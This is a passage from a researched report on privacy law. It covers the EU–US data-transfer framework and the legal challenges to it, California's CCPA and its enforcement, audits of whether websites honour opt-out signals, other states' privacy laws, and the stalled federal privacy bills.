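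President Biden responded on 7 October 2022 with Executive Order 14086, which requires intelligence agencies to keep their collection proportionate to defined national security goals. It also lets Europeans complain to an officer in the intelligence director's office. The new Data Protection Review Court can review that officer's decisions.

Europe obtained this change in US government conduct without a vote in Congress, but the change mostly brought foreigners' protections closer to those of Americans. In September 2025 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that the agencies' new policies aligned the handling of foreigners' information with the rules for Americans' information (PCLOB, 2025). The review court serves people in countries that the Attorney General has designated, so Americans cannot use it.

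### Whether the third arrangement will last

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 adequacy decision. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without enough control. The General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, rejected his whole case on 3 September 2025. It held that the review court's independence depended on the safeguards for its judges, whatever type of legal instrument had created it.

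Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025. *Case C-703/25 P* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds. He contends that the rules for appointing and dismissing the judges do not protect their independence, and that an executive order and a regulation cannot create a tribunal "established by law". He also objects that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior independent approval, and that the president may secretly update the list of purposes for bulk collection.

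The argument about the tribunal's legal basis would be the hardest for Washington to answer, because the obvious remedy is an act of Congress. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain why the negotiators avoided one in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism*. Ordinary federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show a concrete injury, which is difficult for someone who suspects secret surveillance. A new tribunal created by statute would almost certainly have faced lawsuits over whether Congress could protect its judges from dismissal.

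The executive branch therefore bound itself through a Justice Department regulation, which requires the judges to come from outside the government, serve fixed terms and lose their posts only for causes such as misconduct. In the Watergate case, *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court held that the executive must obey a regulation of this kind while it remains in force. The president could remove the judges without such cause only by first withdrawing the protections, so Scott's statement that the president can remove them is true only in that sense. The president had not rescinded the executive order by May 2026.

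The review court has had very little work. PCLOB reported in November 2025 that the intelligence director's office had received one qualifying complaint since the system opened in July 2023, and Scott counted two complaints by May 2026. People rarely know that an intelligence agency has their data, so the low number is poor evidence that Europeans are satisfied.

The oversight board, which is supposed to check each year how the government handles these complaints, has changed more. In January 2025 President Trump removed three of its five members, all Democrats, leaving it without a quorum (Satish, 2026, *Third Time's the Charm?*). Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the firings were unlawful (JURIST, 2025, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*), but the federal appeals court in Washington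 suspended the ruling in July (D.C. Circuit, 2025). LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer was still arguing the case there in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

One member, Beth Williams, has run the board in the meantime, and she endorsed the September 2025 report that found the agencies had complied with the executive order. That finding may be correct, but the board was meant to reassure Europeans by having members of both parties who could see classified material and publicly disagree with the government, and it no longer has members of both parties.

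On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court weakened another basis for the 2023 adequacy decision. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause, overruling a 1935 precedent. The adequacy decision describes the FTC as independent and says the president can remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, which is no longer true. The GDPR requires the European Commission to consider whether a foreign country has an independent supervisory authority. On 31 July Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, the body that brings together the EU's national regulators, asked the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter* to assess the effect of the ruling.

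Max Noll considers independence a precondition for an adequacy decision (*Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). He suggests that the president could bind himself in another executive order to restore independence to the part of the FTC that protects European data, but Noll doubts that this will happen. Greenstein replied at a conference in November that the FTC still has the power and the duty to enforce companies' commitments. This does not answer Noll's objection that the FTC may now refrain from using its powers when the president prefers.

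Even so, *Slaughter* threatens fewer transatlantic data transfers than it seems to. Christakis and his co-authors, who proposed the self-binding approach in 2022 and so have a stake in its success, separate the oversight of companies from the limits on government access, and the FTC matters only to the first. Most EU–US transfers already use standard contractual clauses, which individuals and European regulators can enforce without the FTC. If the Court of Justice struck down the framework because the FTC had lost its independence, certified companies could switch to those clauses. If it found the surveillance safeguards inadequate, the clauses would be vulnerable too, as Meta's were.

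If companies switched to contracts, data could keep moving, but the European rules would lose some of their force in American law because companies would no longer certify compliance each year or make their promise to the Commerce Department. Companies might also face claims for past transfers. In *Bindl v Commission* in January 2025, the General Court ordered the Commission to compensate a person for an unlawful transfer, and Satish thinks the ruling could encourage large class actions.

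The adequacy decision remained in force on 19 November 2026, when Duball reported on both governments' confidence in it. Latombe was waiting for the Court of Justice to rule, and Schrems was preparing another challenge based on *Slaughter* but had not filed it. The General Court judged the decision on the facts of 2023, so Latombe's case cannot easily take account of the firings or of *Slaughter*. A victory for the Commission in that case would therefore not settle whether the framework is still lawful.

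### Whether EU AI law has anything similar

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has no equivalent of an adequacy decision for AI models. A company that sells a model in Europe must meet the Act's requirements itself, wherever it is based. It can do so whatever Congress or the president decides, and the quality of American AI law does not affect whether the model may enter the market. The Act's closest parallel to an adequacy decision is a narrow exemption for foreign authorities that use AI in police and judicial cooperation with Europe. The exemption applies only if their country adequately safeguards fundamental rights.

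Europe therefore cannot use the Act to bargain with Washington as it did over data. American officials would not win their companies any market access by creating a certification scheme or limiting a government program. The FTC could still bring a deception case against a developer that broke a public promise to follow a European AI code. But the US government has not committed to Europe to look for such cases, and if a developer makes no promise, the FTC has nothing to enforce.

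The data transfer rules apply to AI companies. A company that sends Europeans' chatbot conversations to servers in the United States is exporting personal data, so it needs a legal basis for the transfer, as a hospital or social network would. If the Court of Justice found American surveillance safeguards inadequate, the company might have to keep those conversations in Europe until the EU and the United States negotiated a fourth arrangement.

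## California's consumer privacy law and its reach beyond California

Europe influenced American privacy practice partly through a trade relationship that both governments wanted to keep. California needed no such bargain, because it can bind companies that do business with its residents, and few large American companies could give up a market of about 39 million people. Its privacy law exists because one wealthy resident paid to put the subject before the voters, which also helps explain why later politicians have found it hard to weaken.

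### From a ballot initiative to two statutes

In California, a proposed law goes on the ballot if enough registered voters sign a petition for it. If a majority then votes for it, it becomes law without the legislature's approval. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, spent about $3 million of his own money on a privacy initiative. In May 2018 his campaign submitted about 629,000 signatures, far more than it needed.

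Google, Facebook and several telephone and cable companies gave money to a campaign against the initiative, which would have let consumers sue over many kinds of violation. The legislature could have amended it only with 70 percent of the votes in each house. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed a similar law by 28 June, the last day for taking a measure off the ballot. Both houses passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) that day without a vote against it, and the governor signed it. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a compromise in which the initiative's backers accepted a slightly less strict law. Businesses got a law that a simple majority of legislators could change.

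Business groups soon asked for changes, and Mactaggart proposed a new ballot initiative. In November 2020, 56 percent of voters approved the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which rewrote much of the 2018 law and took effect in January 2023. Lawyers still call the combined statute the CCPA.

### Why the legislature cannot easily weaken it

The state constitution bars legislators from changing a law that voters passed unless the law itself permits it. The 2020 measure permits amendments by a simple majority, but only if they are consistent with its purposes and further them, the main one being to protect consumers' privacy. A bill that made opting out easier would meet this test, but one that exempted online advertisers would invite a lawsuit, and a court could strike it down. Repealing the law would require another statewide vote.

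The measure also created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy. The governor appoints two of its five board members, and the Attorney General, a Senate committee and the speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. The agency is entitled to at least $10 million a year, adjusted for the cost of living, so legislators cannot use the budget to defund it. The Attorney General can also enforce the law, so a company may still face strict enforcement if the agency is lenient.

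The voters' measure weakened the law in some respects. Charatan (2023), in *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, points out that it raised one coverage threshold from 50,000 consumers or households to 100,000, and that it excused companies from posting an opt-out link if they honored automatic browser signals. He checked 25,000 popular websites every month from November 2022 to November 2023. Of the sites that had opt-out links before the new law, 24 percent later offered no way to opt out. Charatan attributes this to the narrower coverage, although some of the sites may have stopped selling data.

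### Rights, coverage and the difference from the GDPR

The CCPA applies to a company that does business in California if its annual revenue exceeds $25 million (a figure the state now adjusts for inflation), if it buys, sells or shares the personal data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such data. Non-profit organizations and government bodies are exempt.

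The law protects California residents. They already had the right to see and delete their data and stop its sale, and the 2020 measure added rights to correct errors and limit the use of sensitive data. It also let them opt out of the "sharing" of their data, which means passing it on so that advertisers can target them based on what they do on other companies' sites. Residents have these rights at work as well as at home. In a case against FedEx in November 2026, CalPrivacy applied the law to people who visited the company's website on business, because people often use the same device for work and personal browsing.

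Californians can sue under the law only over certain data breaches, when thieves obtain unprotected personal information because a company failed to take reasonable care of it. If a company ignores someone's opt-out, that person can complain to CalPrivacy or the Attorney General, who decide whether to act. The GDPR, by contrast, lets people claim compensation for any violation that harms them.

The two laws differ most in what a company may do before anyone objects. In Europe, a shoe retailer that wants to track its visitors to advertise to them later needs a legal basis first, which for this kind of tracking usually means consent. In California, it may start at once and continue until the visitor opts out, though it needs permission before selling the data of children under 16. Few people opt out when they have to look for the option. In an experiment that Charatan describes, 1.4 percent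 of people used an opt-out link at the bottom of the page, compared with 12.2 percent when the choice appeared in a visible banner.

Europe's stricter default protects people less than it might because many sites do not respect a refusal. Aziz and Wilson's *Johnny Still Can’t Opt-out* cites research finding that 73 percent of sites using the advertising industry's European consent system kept sharing data after users declined. The sites claimed a "legitimate interest", a GDPR legal basis other than consent.

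Since 2023 California has also allowed a company to collect and keep only the data it reasonably needs for the purpose it gave. This idea comes from Europe, and it applies whether or not anyone opts out. The Attorney General first enforced the rule in May 2026, against General Motors. The company had collected data through OnStar, a service that gives drivers directions and can call an ambulance after a crash, and then kept it and sold it to data brokers.

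### The rules on automated decisions

The 2020 measure directed CalPrivacy to write rules on automated decision-making, meaning the use of software to make or help make decisions about people. The agency's November 2024 draft covered software that substantially helped a person decide, as well as software that decided alone. It would have let people opt out of several kinds of profiling, including profiling for targeted advertising, and out of the use of their data to train certain AI systems.

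The agency first estimated that the whole package, which included security audits and risk assessments, would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Business groups objected, a group of legislators accused the agency of exceeding its authority, and Governor Gavin Newsom warned it about unintended consequences. Mactaggart, who had joined the board by then, cast the only vote against starting the formal process.

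The version the board adopted in July 2025 covers software only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or health care. Companies that use such software must tell people beforehand, explain on request how they used it, and in many cases let people opt out. They have until January 2027 to comply. The board dropped the sections on advertising and the right to opt out of AI training.

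The final rules apply to a landlord whose screening software scores apartment applicants and rejects everyone below a certain score. The rules do not apply if a manager understands the score, weighs it with other information and has the power to overrule it. The 2024 draft could have covered the landlord in that case too.

The GDPR has a similar rule for decisions based solely on automated processing, but Europe's Court of Justice has interpreted it more broadly. In 2023 the court applied it to a German credit agency whose scores lenders relied on heavily, even though the lenders made the final decisions. California's agency removed much of the equivalent coverage from its own draft. The limit on amendments could not prevent this because it restrains only the legislature, so the agency can still choose a narrow rule within the statute.

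### The largest penalties

California originally set the maximum penalty at $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional or involved a child, and has since raised both figures for inflation. Unlike the GDPR, the law sets no ceiling based on revenue, so the total depends on how the authorities count violations. Benesch's *California Keeps Its Foot On The Gas* (2026) reports that CalPrivacy found at least five violations each time an opted-out consumer visited the website of Polaris Industries. At $2,500 per violation, about 73 visits would have been enough to produce the company's $910,986 fine. Companies settle for far less than the maximum.

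| Announced | Company | Penalty | Enforcer | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | General Motors | $12.75 million | Attorney General and four district attorneys | Sold drivers' location and driving data without telling them |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million | CalPrivacy | Denied sharing data while running advertising trackers, and ignored opt-out signals |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million | Attorney General | Often applied opt-outs to only one device or streaming service |
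| October 2026 | Lyft | $1.8 million | Attorney General | Offered no way to opt out in its app |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million | Attorney General | Failed to honor opt-outs |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million | CalPrivacy | Ignored opt-out signals for part of the period |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million | CalPrivacy | Handled opt-outs and privacy notices badly |

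The General Motors settlement, which needed court approval, is the largest under California's consumer privacy law. According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy*, the company sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians between 2020 and 2024 and made about $20 million nationwide from its sales to the two brokers involved. The penalty was almost two thirds of that amount, which is a large penalty for a single state to impose but a tiny one for a carmaker of that size.

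Most of the other cases concern opt-outs that did not work. The California Attorney General's *California Won't Let It Go* explains that Disney's online form stopped data sharing through Disney's own advertising platform but not through certain outside advertising companies. Lyft's settlement, announced in the Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026), requires an opt-out inside the app. Before Disney, the Attorney General's largest fine was against Healthline, according to Duball's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*, and the agency's was against Tractor Supply, according to Orrick's *CPPA Imposes the Largest Administrative Fine to Date* (2025).

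In November 2026 CalPrivacy announced four cases in two weeks. Hunton's *CalPrivacy Fines FedEx $2.975 Million for CCPA Violations Involving Online Tracking* lists FedEx's obligations for three years, which include testing its opt-out settings every quarter. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Takeaways From CalPrivacy’s Four November Opt-Out Actions (And Minnesota’s First)* (2026) describes a fault on the websites of Hertz's Dollar and Thrifty brands. The advertising cookies already appeared to be off, but a customer who closed the settings window with the "X" instead of saving the choices allowed the cookies.

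### Whether websites honor an opt-out

Researchers can observe this law in operation more easily than most privacy rules because the opt-out link has to appear on the page. Tran and colleagues visited 1,016 popular websites twice a month from January to July 2023. They judged 496 likely to be covered because American for-profit companies with at least $25 million in revenue ran them. Of those, 349, or 70 percent, showed an opt-out link to visitors in California at some point. Fewer than 30 percent of the rest claimed not to sell personal data. The researchers examined 428 links by hand in July and found that about 45 percent had defects such as outdated wording or a missing icon.

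Users must also find the link on each site and often fill in a form. Global Privacy Control, the best-known opt-out signal, is instead a browser setting that sends every site a request not to sell or share the user's data. California treats the signal as a valid opt-out, and the Attorney General's first settlement under the law, with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly concerned the company's failure to honor it.

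Many sites still don't honor opt-outs sent through Global Privacy Control. For *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, a USENIX Security paper, Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) crawled 11,708 sites and looked for evidence that they sold or shared data. About a third of the sites with such evidence used at least one of four standard codes that record whether a visitor has opted out. Of those, 44 percent (1,411 of 3,226) recorded the opt-out in every code they used in December 2023, compared with 43 percent in February 2024 and 45 percent in April. These figures exclude the other two thirds, which had no code to check. They may also overstate compliance, since a site can record an opt-out and still sell the data.

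The advertising companies that receive the data also have to act on the opt-out. Aziz and Wilson crawled the 10,000 most popular sites four times between April 2023 and February 2024, using California IP addresses, and opted out during two of the crawls. They concluded that advertising and analytics companies generally did not appear to respect the opt-outs. Some never read the opt-out code, and others received it in a form the industry standard did not cover.

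Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* tested whether retailers' advertisements still followed users who had turned on Global Privacy Control. With the signal on, testers put items in shopping carts at 40 large retailers and then visited news and entertainment sites. Twelve of the retailers appeared to follow them with advertisements. One tester saw the same jeans and T-shirt left in an American Eagle cart. Ford suggested that the tester might have visited a dealer's site, but the testers had not. Pottery Barn argued that the legal opt-out covers only advertising based on activity across several companies' websites. Consumer Reports helped to found Global Privacy Control and supports stronger laws, but any bias would not easily explain why the advertisements showed matching products.

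The most recent audit, published by the research firm webXray in April 2026, reported the worst results. It tested more than 7,000 popular websites, visited from a Californian address with the signal on. PYMNTS's *Study Finds Widespread Non-Compliance With California Privacy Law by Websites* (2026) reports that Google's trackers kept collecting data in 86 percent of the cases tested, Meta's in 69 percent and Microsoft's in about half. Google replied that the audit rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding of how our products work". Microsoft said it does stop sharing data with third parties for targeted advertising, and that some of its cookies are necessary to run its services. Meta did not comment. Tim Libert, webXray's founder, who once worked on privacy at Google, rejected Google's criticism.

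Part of this dispute is about what the opt-out covers. It applies to selling and sharing, so a tracker that only measures traffic for the site that installed it may lawfully keep running. WebXray's percentages therefore overstate illegal sales to the extent that its tests counted such trackers. But the earlier academic studies, which used different methods, also found that most sites failed to respect the signal fully. Californians who opt out get less than the statute promises, and people elsewhere have little reason to expect more from companies that have no such obligation to them.

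### What people in other states received

Tran and colleagues also tested whether companies offer the opt-out outside California. They repeated every visit through connections that appeared to come from Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Illinois. Virginia's law was already in force, Colorado's took effect in July 2023, Utah's had not yet taken effect, and Illinois had no comparable law. By the end, 581 sites had shown an opt-out link in at least one of the five states.

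| Where visitors saw an opt-out link | Sites | Share of the 581 |
|---|---|---|
| All five states, including Illinois | 453 | 78% |
| California and Virginia only | 55 | 9.5% |
| California, Virginia and Colorado only | 25 | 4.3% |
| Every state except Illinois | 13 | 2.2% |
| California only | 9 | 1.5% |
| Other combinations | 26 | 4.5% |

At first sight, this is the California effect, and a much stronger result than Frankenreiter's for the GDPR. Frankenreiter also co-wrote the California study, and the two findings are compatible because they measure different things. A site can show everyone the same footer at almost no cost, while an opt-out that works costs it advertising revenue.

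In July 2023, a visitor to Walmart's website from Illinois could click "Your Privacy Choices" and select a state of residence. Walmart then refused the request because the visitor lived in Illinois, and said it was advocating for a national law. The study counted only whether a link was present, so it would count a site like this as offering the opt-out in Illinois. It is not known how many of the 453 sites did the same.

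Other evidence suggests that companies find it easy to treat people differently by state. The number of sites with a link in Colorado rose sharply as that state's law was about to take effect, so some companies evidently waited until they had to act. Hims, an online health company, told Consumer Reports that its site automatically opts Colorado users out of sharing for advertising. Enforcement can also be limited by state. Lyft's settlement requires it to notify consumers in California about their right to opt out.

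In the General Motors case, a Californian rule protected only Californians. The brokers bought the driving data to build scores that insurers could use to set premiums. California forbids insurers to set rates that way, and the Attorney General found that the sales had not raised Californians' premiums, unlike those of drivers in other states.

The law's influence spread more clearly to companies outside its scope than to people in other states. Of 360 for-profit sites whose owners earned less than $25 million a year, 190 had an opt-out link. Most of these companies were probably not covered by the law, although some may have handled enough Californians' data to be covered. Those with a link may have copied larger competitors or bought a standard website tool that included it, but in either case only Californians clearly benefited.

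### The browser law

Global Privacy Control works only if people have a browser that can send the signal. Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo include it. When Consumer Reports ran its tests, Chrome had about 52 percent of the American market, and its users had to install an extension. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required browsers and phone operating systems to include the setting, because he objected to imposing the requirement on operating system makers.

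A narrower bill, the California Opt Me Out Act, became law in October 2025. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal wrote it and CalPrivacy sponsored it (Sierra Daily News, *California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Opt Me Out Act*). From 1 January 2027, every browser must include an opt-out setting that a reasonable person can easily find and use (Orrick, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*, 2025). The requirement covers browsers on both computers and phones (CalPrivacy, *California's Opt Me Out Act*, 2026). Browser makers that comply are not responsible for websites that ignore the signal (Mondaq, *California Governor Newsom signs browser opt out signal bill*).

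The law's backers expect browser makers to offer the setting nationwide, and the cost of treating Californians differently gives them good reason. A company distributes the same browser to everyone. To restrict the setting to Californians, it would have to decide who counts as one, including residents who are traveling and people whose connection hides their location, and then maintain and test two versions of the same menu. This would save little, because the code would already have been written for California. Browser makers also face less pressure from lost revenue than websites do, although Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, is an exception.

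That expectation could prove wrong. Apple has limited several iPhone features to users in the EU, where competition law required them, so a large software company will restrict a feature by territory when it has enough reason to. California's setting is much simpler than those features and costs its makers less, so they have less reason to restrict it to the state.

Suppose two people turn on the setting in the same version of Chrome in January 2027, one in Fresno and the other in a state with no privacy law. Both browsers attach the same short instruction to every page request. When the Fresno resident visits a shoe retailer that the CCPA covers, the retailer must treat the instruction as an opt-out, record it and stop passing her data to advertising companies. When the other person visits, the retailer can estimate her location from her internet address and legally ignore the instruction.

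California's law will have changed her browser, but it won't require the retailer to honor her signal. The retailer might honor every signal to avoid sorting visitors by state, but Walmart's treatment of Illinois residents shows that it might not. To be sure of the same protection as her cousin, she needs a law in her own state that recognizes the signal, as Colorado's does.

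## How other states followed and why Congress passed no privacy law

Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, counts 24 states with comprehensive privacy laws, up from 20 at the start of the year. An online shop may ignore a visitor's opt-out signal in the other 26 states and in some of the 24. National Law Review's *Vermont Makes 23* (2026) counted 23 states, probably because many lawyers leave out Florida. Florida's law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also earn at least half of it from online advertising, operate a smart speaker or run a very large app store.

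| Year | States that passed a comprehensive law | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | California | 1 |
| 2021 | Virginia, Colorado | 3 |
| 2022 | Utah, Connecticut | 5 |
| 2023 | Iowa, Indiana, Tennessee, Montana, Florida, Texas, Oregon, Delaware | 13 |
| 2024 | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Kentucky, Nebraska, Maryland, Minnesota, Rhode Island | 20 |
| 2025 | None | 20 |
| 2026 | Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana, Vermont | 24 |

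Both Democratic and Republican legislatures have passed these laws. States remained interested during the 2025 pause. *Retrospective* (Francis and Stauss, 2025) describes hundreds of consumer privacy bills that year and several amendments to existing laws. None of the four laws passed in 2026 has taken effect yet. According to National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026), Louisiana's and Oklahoma's laws start in January 2027 and Alabama's in May 2027. Vermont's starts in January 2028.

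### Virginia's version of the law

California went first, but most later states copied Virginia. Captain Compliance's *The SECURE Data Act*, published by a company that sells privacy software, calls Virginia's 2021 law the de facto template for the others and traces it to a bill first drafted in Washington state. Washington's legislature never passed that bill, largely because its two chambers could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue.

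Virginia's law uses the GDPR's terms "controller", for the company that decides how to use personal data, and "processor", for a contractor that handles the data on its behalf. The law professor Daniel Solove (2026) finds in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that every state law defines personal data much as the GDPR does. But nearly all of them rely on notice and opt-outs, as California's does, rather than the GDPR's requirement of a legal ground for using personal data.

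| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out signals | Companies must honor them | Companies may ignore them |
| Enforcement | A dedicated agency and the Attorney General | The Attorney General alone |
| Time to fix a violation without penalty | At the enforcers' discretion | 30 days, guaranteed |
| Right to sue | Only over certain data breaches | None |
| Employees and business contacts | Protected | Excluded |
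| Sensitive data, such as health or precise location | Companies may use it until the person limits that use | Companies need consent first |

Suppose a Virginia retailer ignores opt-outs for a year and the Attorney General finds out. If the retailer fixes its website within the 30-day period and confirms the fix in writing, it pays nothing. A company can therefore wait for the Attorney General's letter before it complies, while a company in California risks a fine for the same year. Virginia is stricter than California about sensitive data, however, because it requires consent before a company uses the data.

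Other states mostly followed Virginia's model. California's is still the only comprehensive law that covers employees and business contacts, the only one with its own enforcement agency, and the only one that lets individuals sue, even over data breaches. Clarip's *2026 U.S. Data Privacy Law Mid-Year Recap* (2026) notes that recent laws closely resemble Virginia's. Like Virginia, Indiana and Kentucky give companies 30 days to fix a violation, but Rhode Island gives none.

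States departed furthest from Virginia's law by requiring companies to honor opt-out signals, as at least 11 state laws now do. In 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon asked the attorneys general of those 11 states to clarify that companies must honor a resident's signal even when the resident's internet address points to another state. If the attorneys general agree, companies could no longer safely use a visitor's apparent location to decide whether to honor a signal, and National Law Review suggests that companies may in practice have to honor every signal nationwide. That would also help people in states without such a law.

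### What companies did to shape the state laws

Virginia is the best-documented case of a company writing a state privacy law. Reuters reported in November 2021 that Amazon had drafted the bill, after raising its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. A company's authorship does not make every provision bad for consumers, and the law gives them real rights to see, correct and delete their data. But its enforcement provisions were all mild.

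Amazon's role in Virginia does not alone explain why a dozen or more other states chose the same model. Legislators with small staffs have reason to borrow a finished text, and businesses like a rule they already follow. The record from the other states is mostly of lobbying. Delaware Public Media's *Delaware updates its Personal Data Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the state's disclosure system listed 94 instances of lobbying on one privacy bill in 2026 and more than 30 on another, many of them for Google, Meta, TikTok, Verizon and Comcast. Both bills still passed, and one lowered the threshold at which the law covers a company from 35,000 Delaware residents' data to 10,000.

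Delaware is one of several states that passed a mild law and later tightened it. Maryland limits the data companies can collect, and Connecticut has banned the sale of precise location data, effective October 2026, according to Katten's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks* (2026). Most states began with the template, but companies have not been able to stop all of them from going beyond it.

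They have had more success blocking a right to sue. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that let individuals sue some companies, but Governor Phil Scott, a Republican, vetoed it. In June 2026 he signed a law that only the Attorney General can enforce. National Law Review's *Vermont, The Green Mountain State, Gives Green Light to Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026) shows that the law is otherwise fairly demanding. For example, residents can ask which specific companies bought their data, and even businesses too small for the rest of the law must protect health data.

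Massachusetts may be the first state to break the pattern. In June its House voted 146–0 for a bill that bans the sale of precise location data and lets individuals sue in some cases (WBUR, *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill*, 2026). The Senate has passed its own version. In early December, while the two chambers were still settling the final text, the ACLU of Massachusetts urged them in *Lawmakers should finish what they started* to include a right to sue, which the state's general consumer protection law already provides. The state's Attorney General supports including one in the privacy bill, according to *Give us the right to sue Big Tech* (Crawford, 2026), an advocate's letter to a local newspaper.

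### The two disputes in Congress

A federal privacy statute has to settle whether it overrides state law and whether individuals can sue. Congress has disagreed over both since at least 2019, when senators from each party wrote rival bills. The Democratic bill would have left stricter state laws in place and let people sue. The Republican SAFE DATA Act would have done neither. In *Big Tech Is Jeopardizing Your Data Privacy*, Blackburn (2026) recalls introducing that act with Senator Roger Wicker in 2020 and 2021.

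Most Republicans and business groups want ceiling preemption, because a single federal rule would spare companies from following dozens of different ones. Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida has argued that whether the law protects an American's data now "depends entirely on which state they're in", as Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reported. A federal floor would solve that problem too, so the argument for a ceiling rests on the cost to business. Solove finds that the state laws have more in common than in conflict, which limits that cost, but the cost is growing as states add different restrictions.

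Most Democrats and privacy groups want a federal floor, and California Democrats have been especially firm. They expect a ceiling to take rights from people in stricter states and stop any state from responding to new practices. States have amended their privacy laws many times since 2018, while Congress has not passed one. If a federal ceiling proved too low, residents would have to wait for Congress to raise it.

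The second dispute, over a right to sue, divides the parties in much the same way. Supporters point out that regulators have the staff for only a few cases, so most companies can expect to escape punishment. Opponents, such as the Free State Foundation (2026), a free-market research group, argue that a right to sue would reward lawyers for bringing cases that do little for consumers.

The opponents' best evidence comes from an older Californian wiretapping law that lets people claim $5,000 per violation without showing harm. Lawyers have used it against website tools such as chat windows and advertising trackers. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 4,700 digital wiretapping suits since 2022. One company told a court that a single claimant had sent "hundreds or thousands of demand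 letters", according to Mondaq's *Federal Government To The Rescue?* (2026). In September Governor Newsom, a Democrat, signed a bill that lets only the Attorney General bring one common type of these website claims. A House bill introduced the same month would go further, blocking both private suits and government enforcement under wiretapping laws when the tracking serves a commercial purpose.

These suits are a good argument against fixed payments for harmless violations, but a weaker one against letting people recover actual losses, which the most successful federal bill proposed.

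### The bill that passed a committee in 2022

In June 2022 Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the Democratic chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, introduced the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. Republicans would get a federal law that displaced most state privacy laws, with some listed exceptions, in exchange for the right to sue that Democrats wanted. People could recover damages only for their actual losses and could not sue until two years after the act took effect. The bill would also have limited companies to the data they needed for the service a customer had requested or for one of several listed purposes, which was stricter than anything in Virginia's law.

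On 20 July the committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2. No comprehensive privacy bill had got that far before. Both votes against came from California Democrats. California's governor and its new privacy agency also opposed the bill, because it would have replaced much of a law the state's voters had approved less than two years earlier. It would also have stopped Californians from strengthening their law later.

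House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, said on 1 September that the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's laws. She never brought it to a full House vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the responsible committee, thought the bill's enforcement was too weak and would not support it. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and Republicans took over the House in January 2023.

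Whether California's Democrats were right to stop the bill depends on whose protection one counts. Stopping it preserved California's freedom to go further, which the state later used, as in the browser law. But only five states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by July 2022, and only California's was in force. People in the 45 states without one lost the chance of a federal right to delete their data and to limit what companies collect, and many still have no such right under state law.

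### The draft of 2024

Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers tried again in April 2024 with the American Privacy Rights Act, which kept the same trade but had a stronger right to sue that would start sooner. Cantwell's support removed one of the obstacles of 2022, but California's officials still objected to losing their law.

A version of the draft released in June then dropped provisions against using personal data to discriminate, along with a right to opt out when companies use algorithms for important decisions such as hiring or housing. Civil rights groups withdrew their support in response. House Republican leaders were already opposed, partly because of the right to sue. On 27 June the committee cancelled its markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, shortly before it was due to start. McMorris Rodgers left Congress the following January.

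The main resistance in 2022 came from Democrats who thought their state would lose too much through preemption, while in 2024 it came largely from Republicans who would not accept lawsuits in exchange for preemption. The second bill was more generous to individuals than the first, which made it harder for the House's Republican majority to accept.

### A bill from one party

Republicans then stopped trying to trade, and in February 2025 Representatives Brett Guthrie, the new chair of the committee, and John Joyce set up a working group of House Republicans. The group consulted interested parties for 14 months, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act*, and produced no comprehensive bill in 2025. Preemption also became a dispute over AI that year, when the Senate removed a pause on state AI laws from a budget bill. The IAPP (2025), an association of privacy professionals, compared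 that fight to the ones over the two earlier privacy bills.

The group published the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. It would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of some automated decisions. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data. The act would cover companies that handle the data of at least 200,000 consumers a year, or of 100,000 if they earn more than a quarter of their revenue from selling it. Companies with less than $25 million in revenue would be exempt. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the act. Clark Hill, a law firm, points out that enforcers would have to give a company at least 45 days to fix a violation, which is longer than Virginia allows.

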